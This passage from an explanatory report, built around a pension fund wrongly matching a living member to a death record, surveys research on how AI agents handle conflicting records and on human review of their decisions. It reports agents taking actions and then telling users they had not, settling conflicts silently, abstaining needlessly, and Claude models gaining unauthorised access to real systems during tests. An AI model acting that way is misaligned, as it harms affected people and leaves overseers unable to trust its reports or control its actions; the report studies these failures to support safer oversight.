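| Claude Code, BrowseComp | 90.0 | 37.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Code, MoNaCo | 33.7 | 37.8% | 13.9% |
| Nemotron, BrowseComp | 32.2 | 59.3% | 41.0% |
| Nemotron, MoNaCo | 37.8 | 8.0% | 38.8% |

The noticing score is an F1 score, so reporting conflicts in the comparison questions lowers it. An agent "followed up" if, after noticing a conflict, it made at least one more tool call and then finished normally. Runs that repeated any call exactly did not count as following up, so the figures may understate how much the agents tried.

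Claude Code noticed nearly every conflict on BrowseComp but usually didn't follow up. It gave wrong answers to about 52 of the 116 questions and expressed no uncertainty in them. Across all the agents, the conflicting answer most often first appeared in the opening tenth of a run, which left plenty of time to check it.

These figures are approximate, because the judge agreed with the majority of three human readers on only 70% of its noticing labels and 72% of its disclosure labels. The conflicts also differ from the one in Marsh's file, because a language model has no belief about whether Jon Marsh of Leeds is alive until it reads that file.

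An agent that abstains may not have investigated either. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) uses matched cases in which an important fact is missing. The fact would forbid the action in one version and permit it in the other. In the permitted cases, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrongly abstained 55.3% of the time when it could not obtain the fact, and 30.8% of the time when it could. The 55.3% figure is harsh, because an agent that cannot find out whether an action is allowed may be right to stop. Stopping is harder to defend when the answer is available. For the pension fund, each unnecessary abstention would mean another enquiry for its staff.

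### Withholding the action

The agents in AgentAbstain were no more likely to abstain when their action would change something. Half of the tasks asked for a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and half asked only for information. When the agents should have abstained, they did so in 58.5% of the tasks that asked for a change and 61.8% of those that asked only for information. An agent that weighed the harm a mistake could do, as Chow's rule requires, would have abstained more often before making a change.

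Liu and colleagues recorded both whether the agent withheld an action and whether it told the user about the problem, since these are separate abilities. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent should have abstained.

| | Told the user | Did not tell the user |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld the action | 59.9% | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 2.6% | 19.7% |

In the rarest and perhaps worst outcome, the agent acts and then tells the user that it hasn't or can't. GPT-5.1 did this in 10.1% of the tasks that asked for a change and GPT-5.2 in 8.6%. In one flight-rebooking task, seven models cancelled the original flight before pointing out that the instructions for the new one contradicted each other. A pension agent could make the same mistake by stopping the payment before reading the pharmacy record. The fund can prevent this by locking the stop function until the agent has retrieved every record.

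*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* examined which source prevails when neither has been given priority. It used 52 scenarios in which a note about the user in the agent's memory contradicted a procedure written by the developer. Three open models, Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, ran each scenario three times in each of three versions, giving 1,383 usable runs. One version put the memory note closer to the user's request, another put the procedure closer, and the third added a rule that the procedure takes absolute precedence.

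In a quarter of the scenarios, the note forbade an action that the procedure required, such as moving a database without the user's approval. The table shows how often each model took the forbidden action.

| Model | Note closer to request | Procedure closer to request | Precedence rule added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 95% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28% | 23% | 90% |

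GPT-OSS-20B usually obeyed the user's prohibition until the researchers added the rule, a general statement about conflicts between the two sources that did not mention safety or permission. A pension fund could do the same damage by telling its agent that the death register overrides all other records. That sensible-sounding instruction would require the agent to ignore the pharmacy record, the only evidence that Marsh is alive.

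The models also did not always follow the rule. Depending on the type of conflict, GPT-OSS-20B still followed the memory note in up to 10% of its decided runs, and Llama-3.3-70B did so in 3% to 17% of its decided runs. Llama-3.1-8B followed the note in 59% of conflicts about facts and 64% of conflicts about how to do a task.

### The order of the records

In conflicts about facts and about how to do a task, models followed the procedure 6 to 28 percentage points more often when it was closer to the user's request. Most of these shifts are too small to be convincing individually, but all six were in the same direction, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. In conflicts about the format of an answer, two of the models followed the procedure less often when it was closer.

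In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested the effect of order on a much larger scale, with almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open models in the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. They gave the models conflicting instructions, such as several ways of capitalising the same field names. When two conflicting instructions were in one message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the instructions were in separate messages, they followed the first in only 23% to 63%.

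The two studies seem to disagree about which position helps. Both tested GPT-OSS-20B with two sources in the same system instructions. The first study found a small advantage for the later source, while Laddha and colleagues found a clear advantage for the earlier one. One study used longer blocks of text and the other used single lines, which might explain the difference. The fund therefore cannot correct for position by always putting its best source first or always putting it last.

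Most of these conflicts were between instructions, and an agent may not handle two conflicting statements about a death the same way. The fund can test whether the order of the records affects the decision by running the agent twice on the same file with the records in opposite orders. If the decision changes, the fund can refer the case to a person. Getting the same decision twice is only weak evidence that it is right, since the agent may be consistently wrong.

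### Telling the user

Agents seldom mention a conflict they have settled by themselves. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, the models settled the conflict by calling a tool in 887 runs, and in 98.8% of these they wrote nothing to the user. Across all 1,383 runs, they stopped to ask in 5.9%, mentioned the conflict while answering or acting in another 5.1%, and did not disclose it in the remaining 89%.

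The 98.8% figure partly reflects the test's design, in which the tool call was the model's whole reply. In ordinary use, an agent often writes a message after the tool returns its result, but that would be too late to prevent a wrong action. The models could also have raised the conflict in a written reply instead of calling the tool, but they rarely did.

Laddha and colleagues found even less disclosure. They searched replies to conflicting pairs of instructions for phrases that typically flag a conflict or hedge, and found them in no more than 2.92% of replies. The search would miss unusual wording, and few people would expect a model to mention a conflict over capital letters.

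Sun and colleagues ran a test that more closely resembles two conflicting records. Each question came with two short passages that gave contradictory answers. GPT-5 acknowledged uncertainty in 3.3% of its wrong final answers, Qwen3.5-9B in 35.0%, Qwen3.5-27B in 49.3% and Nemotron in 68.0%. The smallest model did so most often, so the fund should not assume that a more capable model will be more likely to acknowledge uncertainty.

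Agents can describe a conflict well and still not ask the question that would settle it. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GLM-4.7, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 541 conflicts in the memories of invented people, which the memories alone could not settle. For example, a user asks which documents to gather for an insurance claim. The written policy calls for an individual claim, but someone told the user about an exception, and nobody has confirmed that this person had authority to grant it.

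Two judge models scored each reply from 0 to 4 on five abilities: noticing the conflict, explaining it, being suitably uncertain, asking for the missing fact, and staying faithful to the memories. None of the five models averaged 15 out of 20, and all were weakest at asking. When a person's habits kept changing back and forth, the replies scored about 3.5 for faithfulness but less than 0.7 for asking. The models recounted the history accurately, then gave firm advice as though the latest habit would last.

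When the researchers added six memories on the same topic that had no bearing on the conflict, the average total score fell from about 13.3 to 12.6. Scores for noticing the conflict hardly changed, and most of the loss was in explaining, calibrating and asking. A pension fund member's file could hold hundreds of irrelevant entries.

An agent that withholds an action should also say why. Kimi K2.5 withheld the action without mentioning a problem in 37.6% of the AgentAbstain runs where it should have abstained. This is safer than acting, but if the fund's agent silently skipped Marsh's case, nobody would phone him.

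### What instructions to be careful cost

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful. Liu and colleagues gave three models a strict instruction to check that the request is clear and that tool results do not contradict it, and to refuse or ask if any check fails.

| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% to 84.7% | 44.0% to 75.1% | 40.1% to 62.9% |
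| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.9% to 87.6% | 43.0% to 67.0% | 36.9% to 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.1% to 56.4% | 79.0% to 92.9% | 59.1% to 51.2% |

The instruction greatly helped the two models that had acted too readily, but it made Claude Opus 4.7 worse overall because that model was already cautious. The researchers wrote the instruction knowing all the benchmark's categories, so it might help less on problems they had not foreseen. A milder sentence, written without that knowledge, changed all three models in the same direction but by less.

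Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, helps explain the difference. It separates how well an agent can tell a problem from a normal case from how readily it abstains. If H is the share of problem cases in which the agent abstains, F is the share of normal cases in which it does so, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

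d′ = z(H) − z(F).

A higher d′ means that the agent better distinguishes problem cases from normal ones. GPT-5.5 (1.78) and Claude Opus 4.7 (1.73) do this about equally well, but GPT-5.5 abstains in about 66% of problem cases and 9% of normal ones, while Claude Opus 4.7 abstains in about 80% and 19%. Their thresholds for abstaining therefore differ, much like the implicit escalation thresholds in the previous section. The strict instruction lowered Claude Opus 4.7's threshold but left its d′ almost unchanged.

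The effect on a fund's workload depends on how rare conflicts are. Half of the benchmark's tasks contain a problem, but perhaps 20 in every 1,000 of the fund's files do. At its normal rates, Claude Opus 4.7 would refer 16 of those 20, along with 184 of the 980 ordinary files. With the strict instruction, it would refer 19 of the 20 and about 399 ordinary files, so finding three more conflicts would take more than 200 extra referrals. A program that first picks out files with conflicting fields would avoid most of the referrals of ordinary files, because the agent would never see those files.

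Sun and colleagues found a similar drawback when they asked agents to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. On the MoNaCo questions, the agents admitted uncertainty in a much larger share of their wrong answers, but their accuracy fell.

| Agent | Disclosed uncertainty when wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 1.6% to 60.7% | 30.1% to 23.2% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9% to 60.8% | 8.3% to 3.7% |
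| Qwen-Agent with Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% to 44.9% | 26.9% to 25.9% |

The researchers did not test whether chance could explain these falls in accuracy, and accuracy rose in a few other cases. Even if the falls are real, a pension fund should probably accept them, because it loses more from a confident wrong answer about a death than from several statements that the records conflict.

Yang and colleagues propose a more structured method, in which the model first picks one of six actions (commit, give conditional advice, ask, verify, defer, or try something reversible) and then writes a reply that carries it out. This improved the replies of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4o, but left Gemini 3.1 Pro's about the same overall. A fund can also use software to read the chosen action and block the payment system unless the agent has chosen to commit.

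The agent software around the model also matters. When Liu and colleagues moved Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic's agent software to an open-source alternative, its rate of correct abstention rose from 79.0% to 92.2%, but it completed fewer of the tasks it should have. The service running the model also changed, so the software may not explain the whole difference. A fund should test the complete system it plans to use.

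### Newer models

None of the 17 models in AgentAbstain is among the strongest available in December 2026. There are fewer results for newer models, and they come from tests less like Marsh's case, but they suggest that some models have improved a great deal.

Gruenbaum and colleagues built a simulated company in which one question depended on records that gave conflicting amounts. Six models each attempted it six times, three in each of two agent programs. Claude Fable 5.1 answered correctly in all six runs, GPT-6 Astra in one, and the other four models, including Claude Sonnet 5, in none. This is only one question, but Fable's result is unlikely to be luck, since the other models succeeded in only one of 30 runs.

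*EarthRecord* (2026) asks agents about changes in satellite images and allows "insufficient evidence" as an answer. Each model was asked 12 unanswerable questions three times. Ten models answered "insufficient evidence" in at least 30 of the 36 runs, including Claude Opus 5.5 with 35 and GPT-6 Astra with all 36. Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 5. Most of the newest models can therefore abstain reliably when they are explicitly given that option.

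Some agents abstain too soon. On questions about what an image showed, GPT-6 Astra answered "insufficient evidence" in 38.8% of runs, typically after two tool calls and nearly always without opening an image. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 4.2% of runs, after a median of 12 calls. Both models would score very well on a test with only unanswerable questions, so a test must include answerable ones to detect early abstention.

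### Models that took a real system for a simulation

Real incidents show that agents can also discount evidence that contradicts their instructions. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of these incidents and a fourth. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

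The models encountered signs that the systems were real but gave them too little weight and continued the task. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned and reckless, though it found no attempt at concealment. The evaluator METR agreed to investigate independently.

Here, a user's statement conflicted with what the tools returned, much as the policy file conflicted with the registry. The statement was false, and believing it made a harmful action seem harmless. By the standard in the previous section, the models needed to be extremely sure that the systems were not real, because being wrong would do so much harm.

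The four incidents don't show how often agents make this mistake, because most of the transcripts searched would not have contained conflicting records. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a search of 141,000 transcripts at first missed the fourth case, and that a wider search of 481 million found no others. The models were also running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released versions.

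A pension fund could create the same danger by testing its agent on a copy of its files and telling it that no payments are real. If someone has left the live payment system connected, the agent may not notice. The fund should disconnect the system and check that this worked, rather than rely on the agent.

### How well artificial conflicts represent real databases

Nearly all of these results come from conflicts that researchers wrote or planted. Scoring is easy because the researchers know where the conflict is and what the agent should do, but the conflicts are cleaner than those in a real file. *KC-Bench* (2026) plants conflicts in databases that agents query, and its reviewers rejected any case with a second conflict or an unintended ambiguity. Marsh's file would fail that check, because the towns differ, the first names differ, and the pharmacy record contradicts the register only if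 the member collected the prescription himself.

Real conflicts are therefore probably harder to notice than most of those planted in tests. But they may be easier to resolve, since a real fund can phone a member or ask a registrar, while many of the tests offer no further evidence. An agent that scores badly in a test for failing to abstain might do better if it could ask someone.

In these tests, stopping also tends to be the correct response to every conflict, but many real conflicts don't need an enquiry. If a member's file has one address from 2019 and another from 2025, the agent should use the newer one and carry on. A model trained to do well on AgentAbstain might refer that case too, unless its training included harmless conflicts.

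Time is another difference. In AgentAbstain, only the agent's own actions change anything while it works. In a pension fund, the registrar may correct an entry after the agent reads it but before it stops the payment. Conflicts can also build up over months, and a matching model may accept more false matches as a profile grows. Among these studies, only the shop test in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* has an agent confuse two people's records and then change one, the error that matters most in Marsh's case.

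A fund can get better evidence from its own closed cases. Suppose it finds 100 in which records conflicted over a death and staff established what had happened. It can make a second version of each case by changing the conflicting record to agree with the others, then run the agent on both versions with the payment system disconnected. It should count separately how often the agent mentions the conflict, looks for more evidence, keeps paying the pension and refers the case. If the agent mentions 90 of the conflicts but refers only 40, the fund can have software refer every case in which the agent mentions a conflict. If the agent mentions only 40, the fund needs a program to find the conflicts before the agent starts.

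## What a human review needs in order to catch the error

Referring Marsh's case to a human reviewer protects him only if the reviewer would block a wrong decision. Suppose the agent proposes to stop his pension because it puts the probability that he is dead at 0.72. One reviewer approves 98% of such proposals when the member is dead and 90% when he is alive. Her approval has a likelihood ratio of 98/90, or about 1.1, so it raises the probability that Marsh is dead only to 0.74. Another reviewer, who telephones members and checks original records, approves 95% of proposals when the member is dead and 2% when he is alive. His approval has a likelihood ratio of 47.5 and raises the probability from 0.72 to 0.99.

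Both approvals would appear in the fund's files as a name and a date. To tell them apart, the fund can mix closed cases with known outcomes into each reviewer's work, supply the answers to any enquiries the reviewer makes, and count how many wrong proposals the reviewer approves. The overall approval rate isn't enough, because a high rate is appropriate if the agent is usually right.

### What the reviewer should receive

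A bare request for approval might look like this:

> J. Marsh, born 12 March 1951, matched to death register. Bank and credit bureau also list him as deceased. Stop pension? Approve / Reject

A reviewer could not find the mistake from this. It omits the towns, the pharmacy record and the common origin of the two flags. A better request gives the reviewer the separate records and some way to learn more:

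> Please find out whether our member Jon Marsh is alive. His December payment is due on the 15th. Our pension file has Jon Marsh of Leeds, born 12 March 1951. The death register has John Marsh of Bradford, born the same day, who died on 3 November. The pharmacy recorded that someone collected our member's prescription on 20 November, but not who. The bank and the credit bureau list our member as deceased, but both got this from one supplier, which matched names and birth dates against the same register entry, so their flags are not further evidence. A program linked the register entry to our member because the surnames and birth dates match and the first names nearly match. The towns differ, and nobody has compared national insurance numbers. The agent cannot make telephone calls, but you can ring Mr Marsh on the number he gave us before November, ask the pharmacy who came in, or ask the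 registrar for the dead man's national insurance number. If we pay and he is dead, we will have one more payment to recover. If we stop and he is alive, he loses his income until we put it right. You can pay him while you check, hold the payment until a date you choose, stop the pension, or ask for more records.

The agent proposes to pay on the 15th and keep the case open, with the probability of death at 0.18. The system should show this proposal only after the reviewer has entered a first opinion, because people who have seen a recommendation tend to follow it.

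### Why people approve wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated result and to discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission (following wrong advice) from errors of omission (missing a problem the system did not flag). Stopping Marsh's pension on the agent's advice would be an error of commission. A better approval screen cannot prevent errors of omission in cases the agent never refers to staff, so staff also need to check a sample of those cases.

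Even a little effort affects how often people correct a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations, some labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. If a reviewer can approve stopping a pension with one click but has to fill in a form to refuse, the fund should expect some wrongful stops just because refusing takes more work.

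The evidence for automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the other participants were online workers who had no stake in the answer and earned more by finishing quickly. Pension staff know their work better than those participants knew theirs, but a clerk with hundreds of approvals to clear by five o'clock has a similar incentive to hurry.

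People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy with the general public and reported automation bias of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. If a fund measures only wrongful approvals, its reviewers could end up refusing nearly everything.

People who supervise AI agents also face the problem that an agent's work can look sensible at every step and still be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that searches the web. In the first, participants used the agent to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket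 price that it could not find, and only three participants noticed.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three different displays.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 7 minutes |
| Text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 5 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9 minutes |

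The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. But participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and the flowchart drew the most attention to the process. A reviewer might likewise approve a stop after seeing that the agent had searched the register, then the bank, then the bureau. Participants valued that the checklist showed what the agent had assumed and what it had failed to find, which is a good reason for the sample message to list what nobody has checked.

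In the third study, a new interface based on the checklist helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than users of the old interface that the agent was right. The fund therefore shouldn't judge a review screen by how quickly staff work or how sure they feel.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found the same misplaced confidence among 36 people working with a coding agent. Participants readily caught faults that made a test fail, but often missed faults that passed the available tests because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence. A false match is usually just as hard to notice, since the payment system runs normally when it stops the wrong pension. Software can make the false match visible by showing "Leeds" and "Bradford" side by side and marking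 the difference.

Most empirical work on oversight uses artificial checking tasks, and researchers are only beginning to study how people supervise systems in real settings, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). None of the studies above involved pension records, where a reviewer can sometimes resolve a conflict by telephone.

*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. It also cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task, but can increase it in other conditions. A link to the original register entry therefore probably helps a reviewer more than a paragraph explaining why the agent trusts the register.

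### How consistently people judge matches

Reviewers disagree even when they have the same records and no AI recommendation. In *Enhancing Patient Identification Accuracy in Shared Child Health Records*, a study in Laos, three people reviewed 5,740 possible matches. They identified 3,409, 3,311 and 3,240 matches, and all three agreed on 3,191. The reviewer who accepted the most matches had therefore accepted 218, about 6% of their total, that at least one colleague rejected. Because the study treated unanimous agreement as correct, these figures measure how much the reviewers differed but can't show how often they were right.

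*The promise of record linkage for assessing the uptake of health services*, a South African pilot, used two reviewers who worked independently and a third who settled their disagreements. They reviewed only the pairs closest to the threshold, between 5% and 20% on either side. In *Record linkage under suboptimal conditions for data-intensive evaluation of primary care*, from Rio de Janeiro, the reviewers already knew how the earlier stage had classified each pair. Their agreement is weaker evidence, because they may have followed the earlier answer.

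Two independent reviewers make sense before a pension fund stops someone's payments, but are probably wasteful before it makes a routine payment. As with two models, the reviewers should have different evidence if possible.

### Minutes per case

With a fixed staff, the time available for each case is the total review time divided by the number of cases. Suppose the fund has two reviewers who each spend five hours a day on referrals, a total of 600 minutes.

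| Cases a day | One reviewer per case | Two reviewers per case |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 minutes each | 15 minutes each |
| 40 | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 100 | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 200 | 3 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 418 | 1.4 minutes | 0.7 minutes |

With 20 cases, a reviewer can read the records, phone the member and write down the result. With 100, the reviewer can read the records but probably doesn't have time to phone. With 200, reviewers have less time than the participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's second study, who spent five to nine minutes on each wrong answer and still missed 35% to 61% of them.

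The last two rows show the referrals calculated earlier for Claude Opus 4.7, without and with a strict instruction to be careful. The instruction only raised the number of real conflicts among them from 16 to 19. If the shorter reviews reduced the share of conflicts that staff catch to less than 84% (16/19) of its earlier level, staff would find fewer errors in total, so a more cautious agent can make the whole system less safe.

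The fund can divide the time unequally instead. If 12 of the 200 cases propose stopping a pension, reviewers can spend 30 minutes on each of those and about 77 seconds on each of the others. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, similarly recommends automatic approval for low-risk actions and human approval for risky ones. Most participants found supervision demanding even when their workload had fallen, so the study also advises managers to count supervision as work. Only 20% of participants logged or audited what their agents did. Without a log, a fund could not tell whether reviewers were missing errors in the 77-second reviews.

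Hiring more reviewers only partly solves the problem. *Accuracy and completeness of patient pathways*, a paper on linked health data in Australia, notes that manual review becomes prohibitively expensive as datasets grow, and that some errors remain even after review.

### Laws that require a check

Several laws limit what an organisation may do based on a match or an automated result. They differ in whether the check must come before the action.

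| Law | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Privacy Act, matching rules | Verify, notify and wait before cutting a federal benefit | In force |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Use reasonable procedures for the greatest possible accuracy | In force, but without the 2021 guidance on names |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Give people protection against solely automated decisions | In force |
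| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Have two people confirm certain biometric identifications | Applies from 2 December 2027 |

The American matching rules come closest to what Marsh needs. Congress added them to the Privacy Act through the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. Under the U.S. Code, before an agency suspends, reduces or ends a federal benefit because of a match, it must independently verify the information, send the person its findings with an explanation of how to contest them, and wait until the programme's response period ends, or 30 days if there is none.

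The statute defines verification as "investigation and confirmation of specific information relating to an individual". For income, the agency must confirm when the person actually had it, a check that would have exposed Robodebt's averaging. However, an agency's Data Integrity Board can waive independent verification for certain benefit data if it is highly confident they are accurate, and an agency can act early to protect public health or safety. The rules also exempt the health department's matches for potential fraud, and they don't cover a private pension fund.

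In August 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, relaxed a different requirement to increase use of Do Not Pay, a Treasury system that checks payments against other databases. Agencies normally need a formal matching agreement before running these checks, but Treasury authorised a four-year waiver on 3 September, according to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Waiver of Computer Matching Agreements for Do Not Pay* (2025). OMB's *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay* (2025) states that agencies must still verify a match and notify the person. But the replacement agreement need not cover assessments of the records' accuracy, as a full matching agreement must. The federal retirement service plans to check its records against Do Not Pay under this waiver, according to a notice republished by Modern Action (2026).

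The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that compile reports on people for lenders, employers and landlords to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". In 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised in *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* that matching on first and last name alone does not meet this standard. The bureau pointed out that the risk of a false match is higher for Hispanic people, because just 26 surnames cover a quarter of the Hispanic population, compared with 319 for a quarter of non-Hispanic white people. In its accompanying *Statement Regarding the Advisory Opinion to Curb False Identity Matching*, the bureau also warned that a company could not escape the duty with a disclaimer.

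The bureau withdrew the opinion on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it said that one reason was to reduce compliance burdens, and it described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The statute did not change. NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, explains that lawyers can still use the opinion's reasoning because courts look for the best reading of the law. An appeals court had ruled against TransUnion's name-only matching in 2010, long before the guidance.

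"Reasonable procedures" can still produce a wrong match. In the Eighth Circuit's *Austin Stuart Fraase v. Advantage Credit Bureau* (2026), a background check on a job applicant included his twin brother's speeding ticket. The employer ordered a second check, and a different employee of the background check company made the same mistake. Both checks relied on a court website that listed the brothers as one person. The report also contained a clean driving record, which conflicted with the ticket, but the company's staff were used to such inconsistencies. The court held that the company had behaved reasonably because it had no warning of systemic problems with the website. A pension fund that only meets this standard could check twice and still stop the wrong person's pension.

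Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, legislation and explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their own account and contest the decision. Unlike the American matching rules, Article 22 doesn't always require verification before the decision takes effect.

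Having a person make the final decision does not necessarily avoid Article 22. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had contributed to a refused loan. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to an outside supplier's match score that a fund's staff nearly always follow. Marsh's fund is British, and the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with rules that depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. A separate EU proposal to amend the GDPR was still unfinished on 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

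Under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face matched in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The rule does not cover matching by name and birth date, and it does not apply yet. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*) postpones the duties for this class of system to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

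The AI Act also requires overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on a system's output, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. This awareness is a weak protection if the reviewer has only 77 seconds to check a merged profile.

### When to ask the person affected

In the Fraase case, two employees with access to official records missed the mistake. The applicant spotted it as soon as his supervisor mentioned the ticket. He explained at his interview that the ticket was his brother's, and he got the job.

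Asking the person works best when they have information that nobody else has and can give it easily. The Privacy Act requires federal agencies to collect information directly from the person, as far as practicable, when the information may lead to a decision against them. Marsh can show in one phone call that he is alive. The caller shouldn't assume that he is dead or has done anything wrong, and should be ready to speak to a grieving family.

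Asking people for proof becomes unfair when the organisation does it to avoid its own work. Texas asked some voters to prove their citizenship when another state department already had their documents. If the fund can get the dead man's national insurance number from the registrar, it shouldn't make Marsh travel to an office with his passport. The burden also falls on people the fund has matched wrongly, who are least responsible for the problem. Some of them will be ill, will have moved, or will have trouble with official letters.

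The best test is probably what the fund does if the member doesn't reply. If it keeps paying and looks for other evidence, it is asking for help, but if it stops the pension after 30 days, it has made the member responsible for correcting its match. The American rules let an agency act after the waiting period only if it has also verified the information. When a member suspected to be dead doesn't reply, the fund should keep the case open and send someone to visit if necessary.

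A call can also reach the wrong person, such as a relative who is collecting a dead member's pension. If the fund suspects this, it should ask for either a video call with identity documents or confirmation from the member's doctor.

### Correcting the error afterwards

If the fund stops Marsh's pension and then learns that he is alive, it should restart the pension and pay the arrears the same day, then ask whether the missed payment caused him any charges. It should then remove the false link and rebuild his profile, because if it deletes only the word "deceased", the dead man's address may remain and the next letter would go to Bradford.

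An agent that carries out the correction can introduce new errors. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from mistakes, includes useful questions for checking whether the wrong fields have the correct values again, whether the agent disclosed the error before fixing it, and whether its account matches what its tools did. The questions also cover whether the user agreed to the correction and whether the agent changed anything else without agreement. Requiring consent makes sense for a changed booking, but Marsh's pension should restart even if no one has reached him.

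Then the fund has to find everyone who received the false information. A good model is the Privacy Act, which requires federal agencies to record the date, purpose and recipient of most disclosures outside the agency and keep those details for at least five years. If an agency later corrects the record or notes a dispute, it must inform those recipients. A pension fund that keeps a similar list can write to the tax office or another pension scheme itself, so Marsh doesn't have to.

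The correction must also reach the source of the error. If the supplier keeps its link between Leeds and Bradford, next month's file will list Marsh as dead again, and the bank and the credit bureau will also receive that file. The fund should ask the supplier to remove the link and confirm that it has. It should also search the agent's saved notes and summaries for the false report of his death, then check after the next monthly update that his payment has arrived and the flag has not returned.
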